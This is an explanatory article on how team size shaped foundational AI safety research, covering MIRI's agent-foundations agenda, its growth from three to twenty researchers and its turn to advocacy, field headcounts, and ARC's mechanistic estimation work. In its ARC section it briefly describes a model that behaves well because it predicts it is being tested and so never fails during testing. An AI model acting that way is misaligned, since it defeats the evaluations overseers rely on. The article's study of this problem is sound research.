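# How organisational size affects progress on foundational AI safety research

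## What is foundational AI safety research, and what counts as a small organisation?

Foundational AI safety research studies the basic concepts and theory needed to make advanced AI systems safe. Researchers ask what it means for a decision to be good, or what grounds a system could have for trusting a successor more intelligent than itself, and they work mostly with definitions, idealised models and proofs. Most other technical work on AI safety is empirical and involves training, testing, monitoring and modifying existing AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the best-known foundational programme, and groups of fewer than twenty people have done much of the foundational work since. Whether groups of that size can keep making progress, and what more staff or money would change, depends partly on how one defines "foundational",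 "small" and "progress".

### Theory and experiment

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's case for starting with theory. One of their examples is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search program that varies and selects designs) to build an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found this solution if the experimenters had simulated only the features of the board that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein worry that a machine more intelligent than its designers would find many more such solutions, with much higher stakes, so good test results would not justify trusting it elsewhere.

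They also want an exact statement of the problem the system should solve, and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can start now. They use chess to show why having the statement early might be useful. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a branching tree of moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, so the method was impractical, but designers could now say what their shortcuts were meant to approximate.

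Empirical researchers address the same worry by experimenting on current models. They might train a simple classifier to detect deception from a language model's internal activity, then measure how often the classifier is right. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists a lot of this work. People can use the results immediately, though the results may not hold for the next generation of models. A theory of ideal reasoning applies in principle to any reasoner, but it may not fit any that people build. Much of the disagreement about foundational work is over how likely that mismatch is.

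Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were open to progress now, specific to making AI safe, too risky to hand over to AI systems, and uncrowded. They left out program verification, which they call crucial, mainly because an active community was already working on it. The programme was therefore small partly because its problems were chosen for having few people working on them, and a problem that attracted many researchers would no longer meet the criteria.

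### Agent foundations and HRAD

MIRI's programme belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal agent embedded in the world should reason and decide. The largest part of it is highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, took HRAD to be the attempt to work out, from first principles and without gaps, a theory of how an agent should reason and make decisions. Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. HRAD has four topics:

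- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and find in its model of that world the things its goals refer to.
- Decision theory: how an agent should choose when its choice is logically tied to other choices, as when it plays a game against an exact copy of itself.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to claims that follow from what the agent already knows, when it has not had time to work them out.
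- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can reason reliably about a more intelligent successor without computing in advance everything the successor would do.

The agenda also covers agents that accept correction from their programmers, and ways for agents to learn what to value. Other theorists work on problems outside MIRI's agenda, for example at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) puts agent foundations in the same branch as formal verification, the practice of proving that a model or program has a given safety property.

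### One problem in detail: logical uncertainty

Nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so one in ten seems the sensible probability that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the probability has to be 0 or 1. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box that holds an elaborate ball-rolling machine. Someone may know the machine's design completely and still be unable to tell which of two chutes the ball will leave by, because the design is too complicated to follow through. Nearly all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty, including any judgement about what a plan or a piece of software will do.

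Researchers usually start by assigning probabilities to sentences of formal logic. Each complete and consistent theory that extends the ordinary axioms of arithmetic settles every arithmetical sentence as true or false. Researchers spread a total weight of 1 over these theories and define the probability of a sentence φ, written P(φ), as the weight of the theories in which φ is true. Logicians call such an assignment coherent. Coherence has attractive properties, such as making P(ψ) at least as large as P(φ) whenever φ implies ψ. But a provable sentence is true in all the theories and so gets probability 1, however long its proof. A reasoner would therefore have to know every theorem to be fully coherent.

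Two questions remain. One is how a reasoner with limited time can approximate coherence. Soares and Fallenstein sketch an answer in which the reasoner keeps every assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discards any that turns out to be contradictory. The other is how to set the weights before anything has been proved. This starting distribution (a prior) should give the possible completions of arithmetic some weight, and a computer should be able to approximate it increasingly well over time. Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with desirable properties in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no computer can approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano each proposed another, and Soares and Fallenstein found neither fully satisfactory.

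A solution would be a procedure that takes a sentence and an amount of computing time and returns a probability, together with proofs that the probabilities improve with more time and are reasonable along the way. In 2014, nobody knew which properties of a prior were desirable, or which of the desirable ones were possible, so part of the work was deciding what would count as a solution. Two or three people could plausibly do this work because it needs no laboratory, but they would have no outside test of whether they had finished.

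### What progress can mean

Researchers can make progress by becoming less confused. Someone who began with a vague unease about unproved mathematics and ended with the two questions above has made progress, even without answering either. Foundational researchers often mean this kind of progress, and a group can keep making it steadily while publishing little. However, outsiders have to rely mostly on the researchers' own accounts of it.

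Published theorems are easier to check. One example is Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof. Another comes from Bárász and colleagues, who in 2014 studied programs that can read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. They found programs that cooperate robustly, based on what they can prove about their opponent, and that no opponent can exploit. A correct theorem can still be irrelevant, however. Soares and Fallenstein themselves say it is unclear how well probabilities over logical sentences capture the reasoning of a realistic agent.

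Uptake by other researchers gives some protection against that, though it also depends on other things. Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five HRAD papers. It tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, although some reviewers called one of the papers novel and impressive. Yet Dewey was also fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. MIRI was outside the university system, and its researchers did not write like academics.

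The most demanding standard is use in real systems. Dewey looked for cases where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it, and found none. However, two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, was a useful source of inspiration.

By 2017, MIRI had more clearly defined problems and some theorems, but its work had little uptake and no known use. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether MIRI was making progress. The distinction between these kinds of progress also matters for size, because they probably need different staff. One person can become less confused about a problem, but getting a theory into a working system takes engineers and the cooperation of whoever owns the system.

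### Paper, organisation, field

"Small" can describe the team that writes one paper, the organisation that employs its members, or the whole field working on a problem. For logical uncertainty, these three differed greatly in size. Two people wrote the 2014 agenda, and MIRI employed a few more. The literature they drew on began with Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, and most of its contributors never worked at MIRI.

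Evidence about one of these units can be misleading when applied to another. Statistical studies of science usually count a paper's authors, because databases record them. But an institute of two hundred people can publish only two-author papers, and a group of four can write with outsiders. A funder therefore can't use a finding about three-author papers to decide whether an organisation of nine should hire a tenth person. Team size also depends on the task. If a large experiment needs thirty people, its results will differ from a lone theorist's for reasons that have little to do with headcount.

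The benefits and drawbacks of size also differ between papers, organisations and fields. Adding an author to a paper means one more person has to understand and agree with it. An organisation that hires someone takes on another salary, more management and some pressure towards a common agenda. A larger field can contain more independent attempts and more critics, even if every organisation in it stays small. These levels are easy to confuse. In the discussion under Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), one reply compared the field with two extremes, the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 full-time workers, and the law of universal gravitation, with only Newton. The Apollo figure covers a national undertaking with contractors and factories, while the Newton figure covers one author and leaves out the field of astronomers and mathematicians around him.

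### How many people there are

In September 2025, McAleese counted 67 active organisations in technical AI safety, with 604 full-time equivalents (part-time work added up into full-time posts). He estimated about 300 full-time equivalents for 2022. He also estimated about 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy.

These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He counted teams that work full-time on safety, so he missed people who do some of it within other jobs, and he could easily have missed a theorist in an ordinary mathematics or philosophy department. One reader pointed out that his estimates for past years had all gone up since 2022, and reasoned that the present total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that the estimates rose partly because he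 had changed his method and now gives each organisation its current headcount for every year since its founding. That inflates the early years, so his growth rate of 21 per cent a year is probably too low. Doubling between 2022 and 2025 implies about 26 per cent. If growth has continued between those rates, the total at the end of 2026 is about 750 to 800.

For a newer count, a contractor tried in spring 2026 to map every AI safety organisation for MATS, a programme that trains researchers. MATS planned to publish the results later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by the contractor, gives no total but describes cases that make such counts unreliable. One man held senior positions at four organisations and was also a frequent funder of safety groups. No headcount included the contractor, who spent weeks on the project. Safe Superintelligence, a company with an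 estimated 50 employees, had published a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants, which gives outsiders little basis for classifying its staff.

Theorists are a tiny part of the total. The active organisations that McAleese labels as agent foundations or theoretical safety research have 12 full-time equivalents, or 2 per cent. A broader count that includes some theoretical work he lists elsewhere doubles this to 24, or 4 per cent. The additions are Timaeus and Simplex, which use mathematical theory to study neural networks, the British agency ARIA's work on provably safe AI, and Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI. The field as a whole has grown, but its theoretical part has lost its largest employer, MIRI. According to McAleese, MIRI left technical research in 2024, and he now lists it among the advocacy groups.

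| Group | Work | McAleese's count | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Agent foundations | 1 | |
| CORAL | Agent foundations | 2 | |
| Alignment Research Center | Theory | 4 | |
| Dovetail | Agent foundations | 5 | 2, average for 2024 |
| MIRI, until 2024 | Agent foundations | 10 | |
| OpenAI | Company safety research | 15 | |
| Google DeepMind | Company safety research | 30 | More than 40 |
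| Anthropic | Company safety research | 40 | 119, on a wide definition |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing and research | 50 | |

Dovetail gave the lower figure itself in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024). In a group this small, one part-time colleague changes the total noticeably.

The definition of safety work matters more for the large companies. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles, company websites and news articles for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion column from early 2026. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3 per cent of the companies' staff. Of these, 119 were at Anthropic. McAleese counts 85 at the first three companies and does not list xAI. Glass.ai included security work, protection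 of users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts, while McAleese looked for teams doing technical safety research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Mint that the estimate was too low, but none gave a corrected figure. Arb Research put the number of people adjusting the behaviour of current models at more than 500 "in some sense", which is close to McAleese's figure for the entire field.

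Twenty research staff is a reasonable upper limit for a small organisation, but it separates theory groups from the rest less well than one might expect. More than half of the active organisations in McAleese's table have five people or fewer, and only eight have twenty or more, accounting for 250 of the 604 posts. The theory groups are unusual in that none comes near the limit. The largest still active has five people, and the four combined are no larger than OpenAI's safety team on McAleese's narrow count.

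## What happened when MIRI grew from three researchers to twenty?

MIRI is the obvious place to look for the effects of growth because its size changed several times in a few years and it wrote publicly about its plans at most of those sizes. It had three researchers in mid-2015 and was due to have 20 in early 2020. By the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in their main line of research, and in 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team.

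### Three researchers and five budgets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For its first dozen years it mostly published essays, ran conferences and built a community of people who worried about AI. In 2013 it announced that it would do less outreach and more research. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, joined as a researcher that year and became executive director in 2015.

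By July 2015, MIRI had a research team of three. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, reported that in the previous twelve months they had published five papers at four conferences, had two more accepted and written about ten technical reports. They had also run workshops, visited AI companies and recruited, and two more researchers were about to start. Soares expected a larger team to progress much faster, partly because each researcher would get longer stretches of uninterrupted time. He told donors what MIRI would do with five different sums:

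- $250,000 would pay for one to three more researchers, for a team of six to eight.
- $500,000 would allow about ten core researchers, plus side projects such as hiring one or two type theorists (specialists in a field between mathematics and computer science).
- $1.5 million would pay for someone to recruit top mathematicians from around the world, and for better salaries. The team would then grow as fast as MIRI thought sustainable.
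- $3 million would go partly on equipment, specialised conferences, programming tournaments and larger reserves.
- $6 million would start a second research team, working in parallel with the first and approaching the problem from another angle.

At the highest level, Soares wanted a separate group with different ideas rather than continued growth of one team, since MIRI's agenda was "not the only approach available".

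The type theory project shows what a specialist might have added. MIRI wanted to study programs that reason confidently about programs like themselves. To do this in working code, researchers need to write programs that manipulate and check other programs in the same language. As far as MIRI knew, nobody had fully managed this for Agda, a language used for writing proofs. A full-time type theorist could have built the missing tools, letting the other researchers try their ideas in code instead of on a whiteboard. Another generalist would probably not have had the same effect.

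The campaign raised $631,957 from 263 donors, comfortably more than MIRI needed to fund ten researchers. But MIRI had warned in *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) that ten was about the limit in the near term without a major increase in recruiting. By October 2016 it had still not reached ten. In an online question session that month, MIRI (2016) listed two researchers who had joined in 2014 and four who had joined in 2015. With Yudkowsky, that makes about seven, and two more had agreed to join. MIRI seems to have lacked suitable people more than money.

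One reason is that the job was unusual. Jessica Taylor, who had joined in 2015, described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who can take a difficult philosophical problem and formalise parts of it mathematically. Soares added that the ideal researcher also has a view of the whole alignment problem that holds up under scrutiny, and uses it to choose what to work on. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. A team of such people can be productive with little management, but it is hard to enlarge.

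### The result that came first

MIRI's best-known theorem, on logical induction, dates from this period. In 2015 Soares named five large open problems, including reasoning under logical uncertainty, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant, one of the 2015 recruits, developed logical induction soon afterwards, and Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems and perhaps on a third. The 2016 paper has five authors: Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor.

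Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by running an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the share's price each day is the sentence's probability that day. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast. The prices are acceptable if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition implies many sensible properties. For example, if no fast program can find a pattern in the uncomputed digits of pi, the price of a bet on any particular digit has to settle near ten cents, because otherwise a trader could exploit the error repeatedly.

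The paper includes an algorithm that passes the test, so the standard is achievable, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. The paper settled a good part of what the 2014 agenda had left open.

Outside opinion of the paper was mixed. MIRI's Rob Bensinger told questioners in 2016 that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered it important and theoretically interesting. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it. Bensinger advised donors without the mathematical background to collect many separate pieces of indirect evidence.

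MIRI therefore had its clearest success when it had about seven researchers, but the success owed a lot to one person. Garrabrant reportedly had the idea while walking to work. Without Garrabrant, a team of three or twenty might have missed it. Growing from three to seven helped at least in that Garrabrant was one of the people hired, and colleagues helped to develop and write up the result. Soares later thought the team had spent too much of the year on writing, and could have written less and faster.

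### Engineers, and research kept private

In 2016 MIRI planned to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers. It planned to increase annual spending slowly to between $3 million and $4 million and then hold it there. It already had two research agendas, the one from 2014 and a new one on machine learning led by Taylor.

A year later, MIRI (2017) dropped the ceiling and described its use of extra money as, to a first approximation, linear in research staff. It expected each additional researcher or engineer to have top-priority work to do, and foresaw no point at which useful work would run out. It planned to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers. Earlier in 2017, Dewey had judged MIRI's size to be about right.

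MIRI's plan to grow faster depended on new research directions. Pure researchers who could work independently were still hard to find, but MIRI now also wanted programmers to implement experiments, and good ones were easier to recruit. The new work was speculative, and MIRI warned donors that "most things tried don't work". Agent foundations research would continue alongside it.

According to MIRI (2020), researchers working on the 2017 directions wanted to find entirely new low-level foundations for optimisation (a system's search for good solutions), build parts of cognition whose workings people could see clearly, and experiment on some specific alignment problems. The project that most excited Soares tried to find a practical basis for AI that developers could align. It avoided gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment used to train nearly all modern AI systems. Much of the code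 was in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers.

In 2018 MIRI also adopted a policy of not publishing research by default. Staff could still release work if they had a reason to, and some did. The main motive was fear that the results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. The policy is defensible if the results are powerful, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are.

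MIRI's most influential publication that year was *Embedded Agency*, a sequence of essays by Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is smaller than the world it belongs to, and its own parts can pursue conflicting aims. The essays organise agent foundations around these difficulties. Garrabrant had already divided the work in much the same way in 2017, into decision theory, world-models, robust delegation and the avoidance of unwanted subagents. The essays therefore came out of the older programme, and Garrabrant and Demski had both joined MIRI or agreed to join before the push to hire engineers.

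### Nineteen researchers and "steady progress"

MIRI (2019) reported in December that its research staff had grown by eight in two years, and that a ninth recruit would bring the total to 20 in February 2020. This implies 11 researchers at the end of 2017 and 19 in December 2019. Hiring had gone nearly to plan. MIRI hoped to add about ten more by the end of 2021, and still believed that more researchers and engineers would speed up its work.

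In 2017 MIRI forecast a 2019 budget of $3.5 million, up from about $1.9 million in 2017, but it actually spent about $6 million. The forecast increase works out at $160,000 for each of ten planned hires, while the actual increase was about $510,000 for each of the eight people added. MIRI had allowed for high salaries, and some of the extra money went on other things, such as the eight recruitment workshops it ran in 2019. Still, "linear in research staff" was a poor guide to what growth would cost, because spending tripled while the research staff grew by about 70 per cent.

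Soares wrote to donors that 2019 had been slower than expected, "but I have a sense of steady progress". By this he meant that he felt less confused each week. He and others would get stuck, stare at a problem for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. As an illustration, he described noticing that order theory (the mathematics of ranking and precedence) was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated, after which separate frameworks merged and became simpler.

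He was also disappointed because he had expected exciting results sooner, and said that too much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion. He pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. His inside view was that MIRI was on a productive track and would have results it was more excited about before long.

MIRI kept a fairly flat structure as it grew. Its mathematicians especially followed their own judgement about what to study, and management did not expect them to agree. Demski, for example, spent 2019 moving away from traditional decision theory towards learning theory, in which an agent has to discover what its options lead to. So MIRI's 19 people did not work as a single team, and the mathematical side may have felt much as it had in 2016.

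### The directions that failed

A year later Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory. He kept some hope in the theory, and some colleagues still hoped to rescue the work. Other staff moved to new experiments or left.

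Time pressure was part of the reason. Soares thought the field had a deadline set by progress in AI, so research that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. The word "steady" in 2019 described the direction of progress but not how much work remained. Researchers could become less confused every week and still not produce anything useful in time.

During the pandemic in 2020, many MIRI researchers moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that research and coordination felt faster there, with shorter feedback cycles and more experiments aimed at decisive questions. The biggest change of course that followed was to abandon the 2017 directions, so the gain was a quicker decision to stop. One can't separate the effect of group size from that of a quieter place or a shared house.

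MIRI singled out two pieces of public work that year: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, and infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Appel. A Cartesian frame has a set of possible agents, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pairing. The same world can have many such frames, so the boundary between agent and environment is a choice of description rather than fixed at the start. Infra-Bayesianism is for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. The reasoner uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action whose worst case is best. In 2021 Garrabrant followed with finite factored sets, a new approach to working out what causes what.

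MIRI's successful public theory came from very small groups throughout. Logical induction had five authors, *Embedded Agency* and infra-Bayesianism had two each, and Cartesian frames and finite factored sets had one each. However, MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research overall.

### From research to advocacy

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. Annual spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, as MIRI told supporters at the end of 2024. By then its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. They turned to communications and policy in 2023, when Malo Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive. In its first newsletter of 2024, MIRI called broad public communication and policy change its new top priority. It wanted governments to agree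 to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team from the start but no longer expected it to produce significant results in the time available. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with its own restricted funding. They praised the team's work but decided that parting was best.

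Readers of the newsletter argued about the decision in the comments under MIRI (2024). One asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop paying for research that people could use during the pause. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research but did not have enough hope in agent foundations to continue it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the split but changed their mind after talking to the team. MIRI's leaders did not believe in the work, and an institution devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money and set its own agenda.

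No such institution was ready. Supporters set up a body called AFFINE and applied for funding for several of the researchers, but received relatively little. In August 2024, Demski announced in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He opened an account so that readers could pay him directly.

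Some of the group have since reunited. In 2026 Jeremy Gillen announced, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, that he, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni had formed a team at an organisation called Resolution. They intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team and build new theory for understanding minds. They plan to recruit other experienced researchers first, then interns and juniors. The programme has continued outside MIRI, but only after its members spent about two years without a common institution.

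MIRI is richer than before. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it hoped for. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Reserves roughly tripled. But the money is mostly for advocacy. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary about AI, and by the autumn MIRI was also issuing policy memos, including one on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance. In October, IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reported that Soares, now MIRI's president, wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems. MIRI has kept only a small amount of technical alignment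 research in-house.

In the table, the staff numbers for 2016 and 2017 are inferred from the lists and totals above, and blank cells mark years without a clear figure.

| Year | Research staff | Spending | Main direction | Main public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 in July, 5 expected by September | | Agent foundations | Seven papers published or accepted, about ten technical reports |
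| 2016 | About 7 | $1.73 million | Agent foundations and a machine learning agenda | Logical induction |
| 2017 | 11 at the end of the year | About $1.9 million | Agent foundations; first engineers | Work on decision theory and embedded agents |
| 2018 | | $2.8 million forecast | New directions, mostly private; agent foundations alongside | *Embedded Agency* |
| 2019 | 19 in December | About $6 million | The same | Essays and papers by individual researchers |
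| 2020 | 20 expected in February; some leaving by December | $7.7 million | Main 2017 project abandoned | Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism |
| 2021 | | | Search for new plans | Finite factored sets |
| 2022 | | $5.4 million | Search for new plans | Essays on why alignment is hard |
| 2023 | | | Turn to policy and communications | Public advocacy |
| 2024 | Agent foundations team leaves in June | $5.6 million projected | Policy and communications | Policy submissions |
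| 2025 | | About $7.1 million expected | Policy and communications | A bestselling book on the danger of superintelligence |
| 2026 | | About $8 million forecast | Policy and communications | AI StopWatch, policy memos |

### Did growth help or hurt?

MIRI may have done well with seven researchers and badly with twenty. The dates and the authorship of the published work are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion during the 2025 fundraiser, said that smaller and clearer projects had worked out more often than larger or vaguer ones. The employee thought that the agent foundations team had plainly been worth funding, and that an ambitious project involving many people, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

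MIRI changed its size, its research and its publication policy within about a year. The people it added were mostly engineers, and they worked on a different and riskier problem. If seven people had tried to find a replacement for the foundations of modern machine learning, they would probably have failed too, perhaps more slowly. Of the explanations Soares offered, only poor execution has much to do with size, since a flawed theory would have caused a team of any size to fail.

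Publication counts are almost useless for measuring MIRI's progress after 2018, because most of its work was private. Three people had seven papers published or accepted in the year to July 2015, but there is no comparable figure for the 19 people of 2019. The absence of published results does not show that the private work achieved nothing. The best evidence that it achieved little is that the people who knew most about it gave it up, and they had no obvious motive to understate their results. But they were judging whether it could succeed before advanced AI arrived, and someone who expected that to take another fifty years might have continued the work.

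The record is also short compared with the time such results take. Suppose, for illustration, that major results arrive at random and that a team of ten gets one every three years on average. It would then have a 37 per cent chance of getting none in a given three-year period. If doubling the team doubled the rate, that chance would still be 14 per cent. The lack of major results from 2018 to 2020 is therefore only weak evidence against a large benefit from growth. Logical induction is also weak evidence in favour of a team of seven, because it was a single result.

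There was no comparison group, such as a second institute that had kept to seven theorists and published everything. The closest substitute is MIRI's own theoretical side, where researchers kept working alone or in pairs and kept publishing some new ideas after the engineers arrived. This suggests that growth elsewhere in the organisation did not stop small-group theory. It can't show whether the theorists would have done more in a smaller institute, or if the engineers' salaries had been spent on more theorists.

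Some findings about organisations hold despite these difficulties. In 2015 and 2016, MIRI could raise money for researchers faster than it could find them. It grew quickly only when it changed the kind of person it wanted to hire, and the extra staff then cost about three times what it had forecast. The agent foundations team depended on two leaders' confidence in its approach, and it lost its place at MIRI when they stopped believing in that approach. MIRI had about two years of spending in reserve at the time.

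### Could a small team build safe AI itself?

The size MIRI needed to be depended on its goal, which people also disagreed about. In its early years, MIRI considered having a small team work out the theory of "Friendly AI" (AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests) and then build the system. Twenty people might be plenty to work out the theory but far too few to build the system.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about these questions, criticised the plan in 2013. Defenders replied that MIRI was not really following it. MIRI was then mainly making progress in mathematics and trying to interest academic mathematicians. Dai saw this work as preparation for the small team, since it would enlarge the pool of future recruits and let academics handle the problems Yudkowsky considered safe to share. Dai thought success in this preparation was not worth much if the final step was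 a mistake, and preferred that MIRI try training safety experts for many different AI projects and pushing for regulation.

The defenders thought it was too early to choose. They argued that the mathematics was useful either way, and that if the problem proved too hard for a small team, MIRI could pass most of it to the academic community. Critics replied that wide academic research was dangerous too, because people who cared little about safety would use the results before the safety work was finished. They also feared that MIRI's own work was bringing advanced AI closer. One defender answered that research on how a system reasons about itself seemed more relevant to keeping its goals stable than to making it more powerful.

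The argument resumed in August 2026, after Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, published a history of the alignment community's strategic mistakes that portrayed MIRI fairly favourably and Open Philanthropy unfavourably. Dai objected that Ngo had left out MIRI's own big mistake. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, and more funding in 2016 would have paid for the attempt.

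Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He also thought the plan would do little harm if it failed, because its first step was to solve agent foundations rather than spend large sums on systems that nobody understood. If the researchers got stuck, they would have built nothing dangerous, and if they succeeded, they would understand agents much better and could reconsider what to do next. Dai answered that he knew of no clear retraction of the 2013 plan until much later, and that Taylor had told him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards artificial general intelligence. Dai acknowledged that by then MIRI had a more limited aim, which was to build a system for particular tasks that would end the immediate danger, instead of one that would look after humanity's interests in general.

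MIRI's statements from the time support parts of both accounts. In December 2017 it wrote that a suitable project might be anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration, that none yet met its conditions, and that it hoped to share its insights with leading developers. This suggests that MIRI expected to advise whoever built the system. Yet by then it was also hiring engineers to look for a new basis for AI, and it planned to keep the results private by default. That work was closer to building a system than anything in the 2014 agenda, though it doesn't establish that MIRI meant to complete one alone.

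Events have mostly supported Ngo's view on graceful failure. MIRI's main project failed without producing a dangerous system, and others can still use the published theory. But MIRI spent nearly $14 million across all its work in 2019 and 2020, and several of its researchers worked for years on research that nobody outside can build on. A donor in 2016 would have found it hard to judge the plan's size separately from its purpose, because a group of seven with a new theorem looked like good value if the goal was theory but far too small if the goal was to build the first safe superintelligence.

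## How have other theory groups fared at different sizes?

The effects of size are hard to separate from those of other changes in MIRI's record. They are easier to isolate in the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has worked on related problems since 2021 with roughly two to six people. Among larger efforts, the Future of Humanity Institute grew to a few dozen people inside the University of Oxford, and OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both closed in the spring of 2024, about a month apart, while ARC continued.

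### What ARC wants to explain

Developers usually find out how a model behaves by running it on many inputs and averaging the results. A million test runs have only about a one in a thousand chance of catching a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. A model that behaves well because it predicts it will be tested might never fail during testing. ARC's researchers want to use a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to calculate how often it would fail. They call this a mechanistic estimate.

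Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a simple example in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities and get 10^-18. They need about three million samples to estimate the three probabilities separately, whereas finding the combined event by sampling would take about 10^18. Real networks have far more complicated structure. ARC expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, so an algorithm would have to use it.

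The target since 2025 has been a conjecture that Neyman calls the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be a mechanistic estimation method that, given a short description of the network's structure, does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the method's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but it roughly means that the method must not rely on the assumption that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has.

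### Five years with a small team

Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked on logical uncertainty, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes its reputation for being unusually abstract. In 2022 ARC listed two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to grow significantly over the next few years (*ARC is hiring!*, 2022). By 2023 Jacob Hilton had joined them, along with a changing group of temporary members (*ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, 2023). ARC paused hiring in January 2024. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers and one person in operations.

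| Date | Theory researchers | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2 | How to make a model report honestly what it knows |
| Mid-2023 | 3, plus up to 3 temporary | How to make rough mathematical reasoning about networks precise |
| September 2025 | 4, on McAleese's count | How to match or beat sampling |
| September 2026 | 5 | How to extend the method to trained networks |

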